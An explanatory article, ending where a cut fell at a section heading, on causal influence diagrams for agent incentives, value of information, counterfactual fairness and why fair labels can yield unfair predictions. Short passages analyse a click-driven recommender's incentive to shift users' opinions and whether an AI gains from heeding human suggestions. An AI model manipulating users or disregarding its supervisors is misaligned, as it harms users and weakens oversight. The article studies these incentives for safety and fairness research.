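# Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey on agent incentives, unfair predictions and the value of information

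## What can a diagram of a decision show about an agent's incentives?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for an agent's choices, chance events and the outcomes the agent values, and its arrows show what depends on what. Decision analysts have used these diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. More recently, some AI researchers have used them to represent the tasks that engineers train machine-learning systems to do. From the diagram, they work out which variables an optimal system would use and which it would benefit from changing.

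In this work, an incentive is a property of a task and its optimal policies. A policy is a rule that determines each decision from what the agent observes, and it is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility. Saying that a system has an incentive therefore implies nothing about what it wishes or feels.

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded a working group on agent incentives in late 2020, according to the institute. Carey is now a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to his MATS staff profile. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the framework. The Causal Incentives Working Group's publication list includes two 2022 papers that extend it: one with Chris van Merwijk on agents that make several decisions, and one with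 Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa on unfair predictions.

The main example in the 2021 paper is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want to treat applicants differently by race or gender. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are the student's high school and gender.

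```
race ──> high school ──> education ──> grade ──> accuracy
              │                                     ▲
              ▼                                     │
gender ──> predicted grade ─────────────────────────┘
```

Predicted grade is the decision node, accuracy is the utility node, and the other five are chance nodes. An arrow into the decision marks something the agent observes when it decides. The remaining arrows stand for cause and effect, which makes this a causal influence diagram.

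The diagram contains no numbers. A compatible model supplies them through a function for every node except the decision, and random background factors for whatever the diagram leaves out. The policy provides the decision's function. Many models fit any one diagram, so a result based only on the diagram must either be true of all of them or show that at least one behaves in a certain way.

### Reading independence off the graph

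Information can travel between two variables along any path in the graph, even against the direction of the arrows. Whether it does depends on what one already knows, and d-separation is the test for this.

In the chain race → high school → education, race provides information about education because it affects which school an applicant attends. Knowing the school, the middle node, closes the path, so race then provides no further information about the education the applicant received there.

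A fork behaves the same way. In predicted grade ← high school → education, the predicted grade and the education are correlated, although neither causes the other. Someone who already knows the high school learns nothing more about the education from the predicted grade.

A collider, a node where two arrows meet, works in reverse, because learning its value, or the value of anything downstream of it, opens a path that was closed. In high school → predicted grade ← gender, school and gender are independent to begin with. Suppose a badly built predictor adds five points for women, and someone learns that an applicant's predicted grade was 75. If they then learn that the applicant is a woman, they can infer that her school contributed 70 points.

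Two variables are d-separated given a set of known variables if that set closes every path between them; otherwise they are d-connected. D-separated variables are independent in every compatible model. D-connected variables are guaranteed to be dependent in only at least one compatible model, but Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that they are dependent in almost all of them.

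### What is worth knowing

The value of information is how much an agent's best attainable expected utility rises if it observes a variable before deciding. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly naming the side on which a fair coin has landed, and 0 for a wrong guess. A player who sees the coin first always earns 1, while one who doesn't can expect 0.5 at best, so the value of the information is 0.5. An observation the agent already has is material if losing it would lower the agent's best attainable expected utility.

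For an agent with a single decision, the graph can show when such a gain is possible. (One decision is enough to model supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples; an agent that makes several decisions raises further difficulties, because what it needs to know at one point can depend on its policy at another.) Let $D$ be the decision, $O$ the agent's observations other than $X$, and $U_D$ the utilities that lie downstream of $D$. The variable $X$ must not itself lie downstream of $D$, since an agent cannot see the result of a choice before making it. Then some compatible model gives $X$ a positive value of information if and only if

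$$X \not\perp U_D \mid O \cup \{D\},$$

where the crossed-out symbol means "d-connected". Put in words, $X$ must still have an open path to a utility that the decision can affect, after one takes the decision and all the other observations as known. An observation that meets this condition is requisite.

Gender fails the test in the university's diagram. The path from gender through the prediction to accuracy is a chain, and the known prediction blocks it. A longer path runs from gender through the prediction to high school, then through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the link from gender to high school, but high school is a fork and is also known, which blocks the rest. High school itself passes because it has an open path to accuracy through education and grade. Education also passes, even though the predictor cannot observe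 it, because a predictor with access to it could do better in some models compatible with the diagram. Race fails because every path from it is blocked at high school, which is known.

A graphical criterion, like this one, is a test that uses only the graph. It is sound if everything it rules out is impossible in every model compatible with the graph, and complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Soundness is easier to prove here, and other researchers had proved it by 1998. If $X$ is independent of the relevant utilities given everything else the agent knows, then the best choice for one value of $X$ is also the best for any other.

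Completeness requires more than the matching property of d-separation, which guarantees only that an open path allows some model in which utility depends on $X$. Utility can depend on $X$ without making $X$ worth seeing. Suppose an agent sets $D$ to 0 or 1, a coin sets $X$ to 0 or 1, and utility is $D + X$. Utility depends on the coin, but the agent should pick 1 whichever way it falls, so seeing it is worth nothing. A variable could also change how widely utility varies without changing its average.

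Everitt and colleagues therefore construct, for any graph that passes the test, a model in which the observation raises the best attainable utility. The model works like the coin game. Suppose the open path links an observation $W$ to a hidden variable $S_0$, goes on to a collider, and reaches utility through a second hidden variable $S_1$. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with even odds, and let utility be $S_1 \cdot D$, so that the agent does best when its decision $D$ matches the sign of $S_1$. The agent sees $W = S_0$ and, at the collider or downstream of it, $V = S_0 \cdot S_1$. Multiplying the two gives $S_0^2 \cdot S_1 = S_1$, so an agent that sees both gets a utility of 1 every time. Without $W$, the agent sees only $V$, which is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever $S_1$ is, so the best expected utility drops to 0. The same construction works for a path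 with more colliders, with more factors in the product.

Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but they argued from dependence to usefulness without this extra step. Their criterion also treated $X$ as known when testing its connection to utility. Read literally, it would wrongly classify high school as not requisite in the university's diagram. The corrected result first appeared in a 2019 preprint, and two other teams found it independently in 2020 (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim; Lee and Bareinboim).

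### Responses and fairness

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 preprint by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, covered what an agent would gain from observing or setting a variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that these concepts apply even when the agent has no way to observe or set the variable. A chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. They therefore added concepts for what an agent can respond to and influence, and the 2021 paper merged the two preprints.

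A variable $X$ has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is a value $x$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the background factors such that forcing $X$ to be $x$ changes the decision, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if some model compatible with the graph has one. This is the case if and only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after deleting every arrow into the decision from an observation that is not requisite.

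This criterion is sound because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the non-requisite observations. If no path from $X$ to the decision remains after the deletion, that policy cannot respond to $X$. In the university's diagram, the deletion removes the arrow from gender but not the one from high school. A path from race to the prediction therefore remains through high school, so race admits a response incentive and gender does not.

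To identify a response incentive, the arrows have to be causal, whereas value of information needs only a graph that gets the independences right. A graph with the first arrow reversed, from high school to race, would fit the same probabilities equally well. But it would have no directed path from race to the prediction, so the analysis would no longer show a response incentive, even though the real situation hadn't changed.

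Response incentives matter for counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, if changing a person's attribute would not change the probability of any decision, given the person's actual attribute and what the policy observed about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

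Fairness compares probabilities, while a response incentive concerns the decision in each particular case. A policy that randomises could therefore be fair on average and still decide differently for some individual after a change of race. The proof ranks the possible decisions in a fixed order and replaces the randomising policy with one that always takes the lowest-ranked decision the original might have taken. The new policy is also optimal, because every decision that an optimal policy might take is equally good. Since the original policy is fair, the new one never responds to the attribute.

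The theorem separates unfairness that a diagram merely permits from unfairness that the task rewards. Someone could build a predictor that discriminates by gender, since gender is one of its inputs, but the predictor would gain nothing in accuracy by doing so. With race, every optimal predictor is unfair in any model where the response incentive is present. (A response incentive is not always a fault: the designers of a system with a shutdown button would want one on the button.)

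A made-up example shows how this differs from value of information. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Three quarters of group A attend a strong school, but only one quarter of group B do. Students from the strong school always score 80, and students from the weak school always score 60. The university measures accuracy by squared error.

| The predictor sees | Best prediction | Mean squared error | Cut in error from also seeing race | Effect of changing an applicant's race |
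|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 80 or 60, by school | 0 | 0 | Shifts the prediction by 20 points for at least half of applicants |
| Gender only | 70 for everyone | 100 | 25 | None |

With high school as an input, race has a response incentive but no value of information. Knowing an applicant's race would not improve the predictions, because race adds no information about grades once the school is known. The predictions still respond to race, since many of these applicants would have attended a different school if their race had been different. Removing high school reverses both results. The predictions no longer respond to race, but knowing race would now make them more accurate. Predicting 75 for group A and 65 for group B would reduce the mean squared error from 100 to 75.

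Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the input, but with these numbers the university's predictions would then be no more accurate than a flat average. The new value of information is also a warning. If a later input correlated with race, as a postcode might, a predictor trained for accuracy would have an incentive to use it, and the unfairness would return even though no one had given the system access to race.

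### What is worth controlling

The value of control for a variable is how much the agent's best attainable expected utility rises when the agent may also decide how that variable behaves. In the coin game, control of the coin is worth 0.5 to a player who cannot see it, because a player who could lay it heads up every time would always win. A graph admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if a directed path leads from the variable to a utility after the same deletion of non-requisite arrows.

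Education and grade both pass this test in the university's diagram, since a predictor that could give every student the same grade would never be wrong. But this predictor can't change anyone's grade, so the same problem arises here as with the chess program.

An instrumental control incentive requires the means as well as the use. Take an optimal policy and a particular set of observations $o$. Imagine that $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually made; write $U_{X_d}$ for the resulting utility. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

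$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o].$$

The graph admits an incentive to control $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. In the university's diagram, the prediction affects only accuracy, so the predictor has no incentive to control grades. If lecturers saw the predictions and marked with them in mind, the diagram would need an arrow from predicted grade to grade, and the predictor could then have an incentive to make its forecasts come true.

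The 2021 paper illustrates control with a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and the system may do better by making the user more predictable. Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. This removes the path through opinions as long as the model captures what the user would have clicked on without the influence of earlier posts.

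After the path is cut, posts can still shift the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy moves the variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it. A graph admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, as they still are in the redesigned recommender.

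## When is an observation worth having to an agent that makes several decisions?

The university's predictor makes one decision about each applicant, but many AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), make a series of decisions. Researchers had proposed several graphical tests for this case by 2000, but nobody had proved any of them complete. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved that one of the tests is complete as long as the agent remembers enough.

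### How much the agent has to remember

The test comes from *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000), which describes a breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them, at a higher price if they are healthy. Once a month, a vet gives each pig an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records, so each decision is based only on that month's result.

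Suppose a pig tests positive in the third month. Whether treatment is worth the cost depends on how likely the pig is to be ill, which depends on the rules for treating pigs in the first two months. But the best rules for those months depend on what will happen in the third, so the breeder has to choose all the rules together.

In a soluble diagram this circle never arises. One can put the decisions in an order such that the best rule for each is the same whatever rules the agent followed earlier. To test for this, add to every decision $D_i$ an extra parent $\Pi_i$ that stands for the rule followed there. With $O_i$ for the observations at $D_i$, the diagram is soluble if some ordering satisfies

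$$\{\Pi_j : j < i\} \perp U_{D_i} \mid O_i \cup \{D_i\} \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\perp$ means "d-separated" and $U_{D_i}$ again stands for the utilities downstream of the decision. An analyst can then find an optimal policy by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

Older work on influence diagrams usually assumed "no forgetting", meaning that at each decision the agent knows all its earlier observations and choices. This always makes a diagram soluble, but a diagram can be soluble without it. If the vet could see a pig's true condition each month, the breeder could throw away the old records and the diagram would still be soluble, because, given the pig's current condition, the past would have no further bearing on its future health.

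### Deleting arrows one at a time

Nilsson and Lauritzen's procedure applies the single-decision test repeatedly. It deletes an arrow whose observation is not requisite, tests the remaining arrows again, and stops when every arrow left is requisite.

The repetition matters because one deletion can make another possible. For example, an agent might see how a coin lands and make a first decision, then make a second decision knowing both the coin's result and its first choice. Its utility depends only on the two choices.

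At first the arrow from the coin to the first decision passes the test, because the coin could affect utility through the second decision. But the agent has no use for the coin at the second decision, because utility depends only on the agent's two choices. Deleting the arrow from the coin to the second decision removes the coin's only other route to utility, so the arrow to the first decision can be deleted too.

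The order of the deletions doesn't affect the final diagram. In a soluble diagram, a single pass from the last decision to the first is enough, and its running time grows only with the number of decisions times the size of the graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the deletions never lower the best attainable expected utility, so the test is sound.

The 2022 theorem applies to any soluble diagram with an arrow from a chance variable $X$ to a decision $D$. It shows that $X$ has positive value of information for $D$ in some compatible model if and only if the arrow survives the procedure. If the agent doesn't yet observe a variable, one can add the arrow and then apply the same test, provided that the diagram remains soluble.

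### Why the coin game fails, and how to repair it

Proving completeness requires finding, for every surviving arrow, a model in which the observation has value. A version of the coin game always works when there is one decision, but with two, the agent may be able to answer the question later without relying on the first decision.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) give a clear version of the problem and its solution in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The table lists the arrows in their diagram and two games whose rules fit it. In both games, the question is whether seeing the coin $X$ is worth anything at the first decision.

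| Node | Arrows from | Coin game | Two-bit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin $X$ | none | 0 or 1, even odds | 0 or 1, even odds |
| First decision $D_1$ | $X$ | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Index $I$ | $D_1$ | copies $D_1$ | copies $D_1$ |
| Hidden string $Q$ | none | not used | two random bits, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ |
| Revealed bit $W$ | $I$, $Q$ | not used | $Q_I$, the bit at position $I$ |
| Second decision $D_2$ | $X$, $I$, $W$ | 0 or 1 | a position $j$ and a bit $b$ |
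| Utility | $X$, $Q$, $D_2$ | 1 if $D_2 = X$ | 1 if $j = X$, plus 1 if $b = Q_j$ |

The procedure removes none of the arrows into decisions. In the coin game, the agent could copy the coin at $D_1$, read its own copy from the index, and repeat it at $D_2$ to earn 1. But it also sees the coin directly at $D_2$, so it can earn 1 whatever it chooses at $D_1$. Observing the coin at $D_1$ is therefore worth nothing in this model, even though the procedure keeps the arrow.

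The first decision matters in the two-bit game because it selects which bit of the hidden string the agent will learn. At $D_2$, the agent reports a position and the bit it believes is there. It earns one point if the position matches the coin and another if the bit is correct.

We can work backwards from $D_2$. If the index matches the coin, the agent knows the bit at the right position and can earn 2. If it doesn't match, the agent does best to name the position that matches the coin and guess the bit, for an expected $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Reporting the bit it knows would earn only 1, because the position would be wrong. This rule for $D_2$ is best whatever the agent did at $D_1$, as solubility requires.

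An agent that sees the coin at $D_1$ can always make the index match it, and earns 2 every time. Without the observation, the index matches only half the time under any rule, so the best expected total is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75.$$

Seeing the coin at $D_1$ is worth 0.25. If the agent doesn't see the coin then, it can still name it at $D_2$ without help, but it can't be sure of having the matching bit.

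### The proof for any number of decisions

Van Merwijk and colleagues generalize this repair. For each remaining arrow from an observation to a decision, they choose a set of paths, which they call a system. One path runs from the decision to a utility and carries the agent's influence. Another links the observation to the same utility and stays open given what else the agent knows. If that path contains colliders, further paths carry their values to the decision.

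A path in one system may run through another decision. In the two-bit game, $D_1$ influences utility through the index and then $D_2$, so the agent needs a reason at $D_2$ to pass on what the index shows. The arrow from the index to $D_2$ therefore needs its own system, which involves the hidden string. That system may run through later decisions that also need systems. The result is a tree of systems with the original arrow at its root.

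Two systems may need the same node in different roles. The proof therefore copies nodes until each copy has one place in the tree, then prunes arrows that the tree doesn't use, except for arrows into decisions. A map called a diagram homomorphism links each copy to its original and preserves node types. Every copy of a decision must receive every copy of the original's observations. If one decision has two copies, an arrow must also join them.

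These conditions ensure that the agent has the same information in both diagrams. Any model of the enlarged diagram can then be converted into a model of the original, where each node holds the values of all its copies and each utility is the sum of its copies. So an observation with positive value in the enlarged diagram also has positive value in the original.

The last step is backward induction. At the final decision, the agent can earn the full reward only by passing on what it observes there. Given that it will do so, the same holds at the previous decision, and so on back to $D$. At $D$, the agent must copy $X$, and the construction ensures that it can do this only by observing $X$.

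### An AI that receives suggestions

The 2022 paper applies the test to a model of supervision that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. An AI acts over several steps, and at each step a human suggests an action. In the diagram, the human is part of the environment, and the AI observes only the latest suggestion. The procedure deletes no arrows, so the suggestions can have positive value of information. This formalizes Milli and colleagues' claim that such an AI can learn about its reward from the human's suggestions. The conclusion also holds in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the human's actions change the environment directly.

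The theorem doesn't strictly apply if the state of the environment carries over between steps and the AI remembers no earlier suggestions, because the problem, like the pig breeder's, is then not soluble. The conclusion is still right, as a game with one important step shows. In this game, the human knows which of two actions will earn a reward and suggests that one. An AI that sees the suggestion always earns the reward, while one that doesn't can expect to earn it half the time.

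This result offers only modest reassurance to anyone who wants an AI to listen to its supervisors. In another model that fits the same diagram, the human suggests actions at random, so the AI loses nothing by ignoring the suggestions.

Van Merwijk and colleagues added the multi-decision test to *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's open-source Python library. The library's earlier test handled only one decision. *PyCID* also computes optimal policies for diagrams with numbers filled in, and Nash equilibria (sets of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) for diagrams with several agents.

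### Remembering one's own decisions

The theorem covers observations of chance variables but not memories of past decisions, for which the test is incomplete. The earlier example of a coin and two decisions shows why. Once both arrows from the coin are gone, the remaining arrows run from the first decision to the second and from each decision to utility. The procedure keeps the arrow between the decisions because the first decision affects utility by a route that the second doesn't block.

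Yet remembering the first choice is worthless in every model of this diagram, because the agent can plan an optimal pair of choices in advance. For instance, if it gets a reward of 1 for choosing the same number twice, it can plan to choose 1 both times.

An agent can benefit from remembering an earlier decision when that decision carries information it would otherwise lack. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second, when it must name the side that landed up. If it remembers its first choice, it can use that choice to record the side and always earn 1. Otherwise it can expect to earn only 0.5. This diagram is not soluble, because the agent can't tell what its first choice means without knowing the rule it followed in making that choice.

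### When the diagram is not soluble

Solubility fails in another way if an agent sees a coin at both decisions but has forgotten its first choice by the second. Suppose again that utility depends only on the two choices. The deletion procedure can't remove either of the coin's arrows first, because the coin appears useful at each decision when it might affect the other. But the agent doesn't need the coin at either decision, since it can still plan the best pair of choices in advance.

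Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion handles cases like this by considering several decisions together. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the idea with two observations, $C_1$ and $C_2$, both available at each of two decisions. Suppose that, given $C_1$ and the choices, $C_2$ has no further connection to the reward. Let $\mu(c_1, c_2)$ be what the case $C_1 = c_1$ contributes to expected reward if the agent acts as it would on seeing $c_2$. Then

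$$\sum_{c_1, c_2} P(c_2 \mid c_1)\, \mu(c_1, c_2) \;\le\; \sum_{c_1} \mu\big(c_1, c_2^*(c_1)\big),$$

where $c_2^*(c_1)$ is the value of $C_2$ that makes the contribution largest. The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The agent can therefore ignore the real $C_2$ and act at both decisions as though it had seen $c_2^*(c_1)$, which it can work out from $C_1$.

The full criterion has two stages. Three conditions establish that one can write the expected reward in a suitable form, and a further check establishes that the agent can infer a good value for everything it stops observing. In outline, the three conditions are:

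1. The outcome is d-separated from the rules followed at the chosen decisions, given those decisions and the observations the agent keeps.
2. Each observation the agent keeps is d-separated from the earlier rules and the earlier variables it will ignore, given the kept observations and chosen decisions that come before.
3. The variables have an order in which each chosen decision comes after everything it depends on and before everything it affects.

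If all of this holds, the observations that the agent drops are worthless. It is not known whether the criterion finds every worthless observation.

Carey and colleagues answered part of the question, for diagrams in which every decision can affect the outcome and every observation passes the single-decision test. They proved that if the first condition also fails throughout such a diagram, in a sense they define for each observation, then any observation in it is material in some compatible model. This includes remembered decisions, which the 2022 theorem left out. The proof uses strings of bits too long for the agent to pass the missing information through its other observations.

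The other two conditions and the final check remain unsettled. The third condition is easy to meet alone, since any graph without cycles has the kind of order it requires, but it is much harder to meet together with the second. When these conditions fail, Carey and colleagues can still find the paths that a proof would need, but they have not found a general way to turn those paths into a model in which the observation matters.

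The agent may be able to get the same information through its earlier decisions, without the observation. Suppose it needs to know a bit $Z$ at a decision where it can't see $Z$. At one earlier decision it can send some other bit, and at a second it can send the same bit if $Z = 0$ and the opposite if $Z = 1$. Comparing the two messages reveals $Z$. In one diagram, Carey and colleagues prevented such leaks by adding noise, and the best expected total was 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. When they added two more decisions to the diagram, the agent could earn the maximum of 11 without the observation.

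*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, still lists a complete criterion for this general setting as an open problem.

### How large the value can be

A surviving arrow shows that an observation could have value, but not how much. The absolute gain has no upper limit because it grows with the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the two-bit game by 100, for example, raises the gain from 0.25 to 25. The ratio of the best total with the observation to the best total without it stays the same under such scaling. In that game it is $2/1.75$, or about 1.14.

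In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest such ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. They represent a decision problem as a tree of possible histories, with fixed probabilities for chance events, and group together points the agent can't tell apart. Extra information splits some of these groups.

In their simplest example, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer can't tell which. Suppose buying a good car and declining a bad one are each worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. An inspection then raises the buyer's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2, and no other payoffs give a higher ratio.

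For larger problems, one starts with a strategy for the better-informed agent and draws a graph of the outcomes it can reach. Two outcomes conflict, and an edge joins them, if no strategy without the extra information could reach both. Now give each outcome $v$ a weight $w_v \ge 0$, in such a way that no set of mutually compatible outcomes weighs more than 1 in total. The better-informed agent can collect all the weight, while the other can collect only a compatible set. For that strategy, the largest possible ratio is therefore

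$$\max \sum_v w_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in S} w_v \le 1 \text{ for every compatible set } S.$$

Graph theorists call this quantity the fractional chromatic number. The answer for the whole problem is the highest value over all of the better-informed agent's strategies.

If an agent forgets nothing, the largest factor by which perfect information can increase its payoff is always a whole number. The largest factor by which restoring a forgetful agent's memory can increase its payoff may not be a whole number. Berker and colleagues construct a problem with five outcomes in a ring, each in conflict with its two neighbours. An agent with full recall can collect all five, but a forgetful one can collect at most two, so the ratio is $5/2$.

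These ratios are hard to compute. Deciding whether perfect information can reach a given ratio is NP-complete, and the same question about recall is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder. The ratio for perfect information becomes manageable when only a few points in the tree look alike to the agent.

For a single model with known payoffs, an analyst can instead solve the influence diagram with and without the observation and take the difference in expected utility. This takes care when the agent forgets things. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) notes that existing solvers may assume perfect recall or settle on a policy that is not the best overall. Either could give the wrong value for the observation.

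## How can a model trained on fair labels make unfair predictions?

Value of information also helps explain a problem in supervised learning. A model can treat two groups differently even when its training labels, the recorded outcomes it learns to predict, don't differ on average between the groups. It can also turn a tiny difference in the labels into a huge one in its predictions. The labels are therefore not always the cause of a model's unfairness, although people often blame them. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) worked out when accurate prediction can require a model to introduce or amplify differences between groups.

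They measure the effect by comparing two gaps. Let $A$ be a sensitive attribute with groups $a_0$ and $a_1$. Let $Y$ be the label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The introduced total variation is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a_0]\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_0]\big|.$$

A positive value means the gap between the groups is wider in the predictions than in the labels. A perfectly accurate model always gets zero. So does a model that reverses the gap without changing its size, because both gaps are absolute values.

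### How a small gap becomes a large one

In the paper's hiring example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, and its only input is their degree. Maths graduates make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and the rest studied statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rate is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, a gap of 0.012.

If the model is trained with squared error, its best prediction is the pass rate for each degree, 0.51 or 0.49. The average predictions then have the same gap as the labels, so the introduced total variation is zero.

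Zero-one loss counts only whether a prediction is right or wrong, so the best prediction is whichever result is more likely. The model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, so it predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. The gap is now 0.6, and the model introduced 0.588 of it. Its predictions are right only 51% of the time.

### Separation and sufficiency

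Two older fairness standards also compare predictions with outcomes. Separation requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires the outcome to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction.

When the label is 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1, separation rules out introduced total variation. Under separation, people who pass get the same average prediction $p$ in both groups, and people who fail get the same average $q$. The gap in predictions is therefore $|p - q|$ times the gap in labels, and $|p - q|$ is at most 1. By the same argument with predictions and labels exchanged, a yes-or-no predictor that satisfies sufficiency can never narrow the gap.

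Sufficiency does not prevent the gap from widening. The zero-one hiring model satisfies it exactly, since everyone it predicts will pass is a mathematician, and male and female mathematicians pass equally often. The model fails separation because, among applicants who actually pass, the men are much more likely than the women to have a maths degree. The squared-error model also fails separation, even though it introduces no gap.

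For labels with more than two values, Ashurst and colleagues use mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They show that

$$I(\hat{Y}; A) - I(Y; A) = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y) - I(Y; A \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The left side measures how much more information the predictions contain about the attribute than the labels do. The first term on the right measures how far the model violates separation, and the second measures how far it violates sufficiency.

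### A criterion for any loss

Almost any task allows a badly built predictor to widen a gap, so Ashurst and colleagues consider only optimal ones. They prove that a graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has positive introduced total variation if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. (A feature is an input to the predictor, and the d-connection here is with nothing else known.)

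The criterion is sound because some optimal predictor uses only requisite features, which is also why the criterion for response incentives is sound. If all of those features are independent of the attribute, that predictor's average prediction is the same for every group.

To prove completeness, the paper constructs a model for every graph that meets the criterion. In a simple case, the label is $+1$ for 60% of each group and $-1$ for the rest. A record gives the correct label for everyone in the first group but is blank for everyone in the second. A predictor rewarded with $\hat{Y} \cdot Y$ does best to copy the record for the first group, so its average prediction there is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. It does best to predict $+1$ for everyone in the second group, so its average prediction there is 1. The average prediction therefore differs by 0.8 between the groups, even though the average label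 is the same in both.

This criterion is easy for a graph to meet, because a predictor usually needs some feature correlated with sex or race. The hiring model, for example, needs the applicant's degree.

### Losses that reward the expected label

In the last example, a predictor trained on squared error would predict 0.2 whenever the record was blank, and the gap would disappear. Squared error is a P-admissible loss, meaning that the optimal prediction is the expected label given the features. Cross-entropy, a standard loss for models that output probabilities, is also P-admissible.

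With a P-admissible loss, optimal predictors can be bound to widen the gap only if two further conditions hold:

- The sensitive attribute is not itself a feature.
- The attribute passes the graphical test for value of information: it is d-connected to the utility given the features.

To see why both are needed, write $X$ for the features. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, a] \,\big|\, a\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a].$$

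The middle step is valid if $X$ includes the attribute, or if the attribute adds no information about the label once $X$ is known. In either case, each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the predictions can't have a gap between groups that the labels don't have.

Ashurst and colleagues proved that these conditions are necessary but did not prove that they are sufficient, so a graph might meet all of them and still have no compatible model in which the gap must widen. The hiring graph fails the second condition because gender doesn't help predict the result once the degree is known.

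### The music test

The paper's other main example meets every condition. A model uses the result of an initial test that is biased against women to predict who will pass the final test of a music course.

```
gender ──> initial test <── aptitude ──> final test ──> accuracy
                │                                          ▲
                ▼                                          │
         predicted result ─────────────────────────────────┘
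```

There are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each have high aptitude. In the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass. These rates are the same for men and women, so the labels have no gender gap. In the initial test, every high-aptitude man passes, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of men and 5% of women pass it.

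Half of all students pass the initial test, and 95% of those who pass have high aptitude. A student who passes the initial test therefore has a $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$ chance of passing the final test. Applying Bayes' rule in the same way to the other rows and columns gives the best predictions under squared error.

| Initial test | Share of men | Share of women | Prediction without gender | Prediction for men, with gender | Prediction for women, with gender |
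|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Fail | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Group average | | | 0.520 for men, 0.480 for women | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without gender as a feature, the predictions have a gap of about 0.04. The model has to interpret a fail the same way for every student, but a fail is stronger evidence of low aptitude in a man. Every man who fails has low aptitude, whereas nearly a tenth of the women who fail have high aptitude. If the model is also given the student's gender, it can interpret the result correctly for each group, and the gap disappears.

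For any graph and any P-admissible loss, no task can require an optimal predictor to widen the gap if the sensitive attribute is a feature. Chiappa and Isaac had pointed out the same effect in linear models in 2019. The result contradicts the common idea that a model is fairer without access to sex or race.

The change lowers the prediction for women who pass the initial test from 0.905 to 0.903, which may seem unfair to them, since they passed a test that was harder for women. Most of the benefit goes to women with low aptitude, whose average prediction rises from about 0.14 to 0.17. The average for high-aptitude women rises only from 0.824 to 0.826, while equally able men get 0.907. The group averages match because the model's predictions are too low for high-aptitude women and too high for low-aptitude women.

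### Turning scores into decisions

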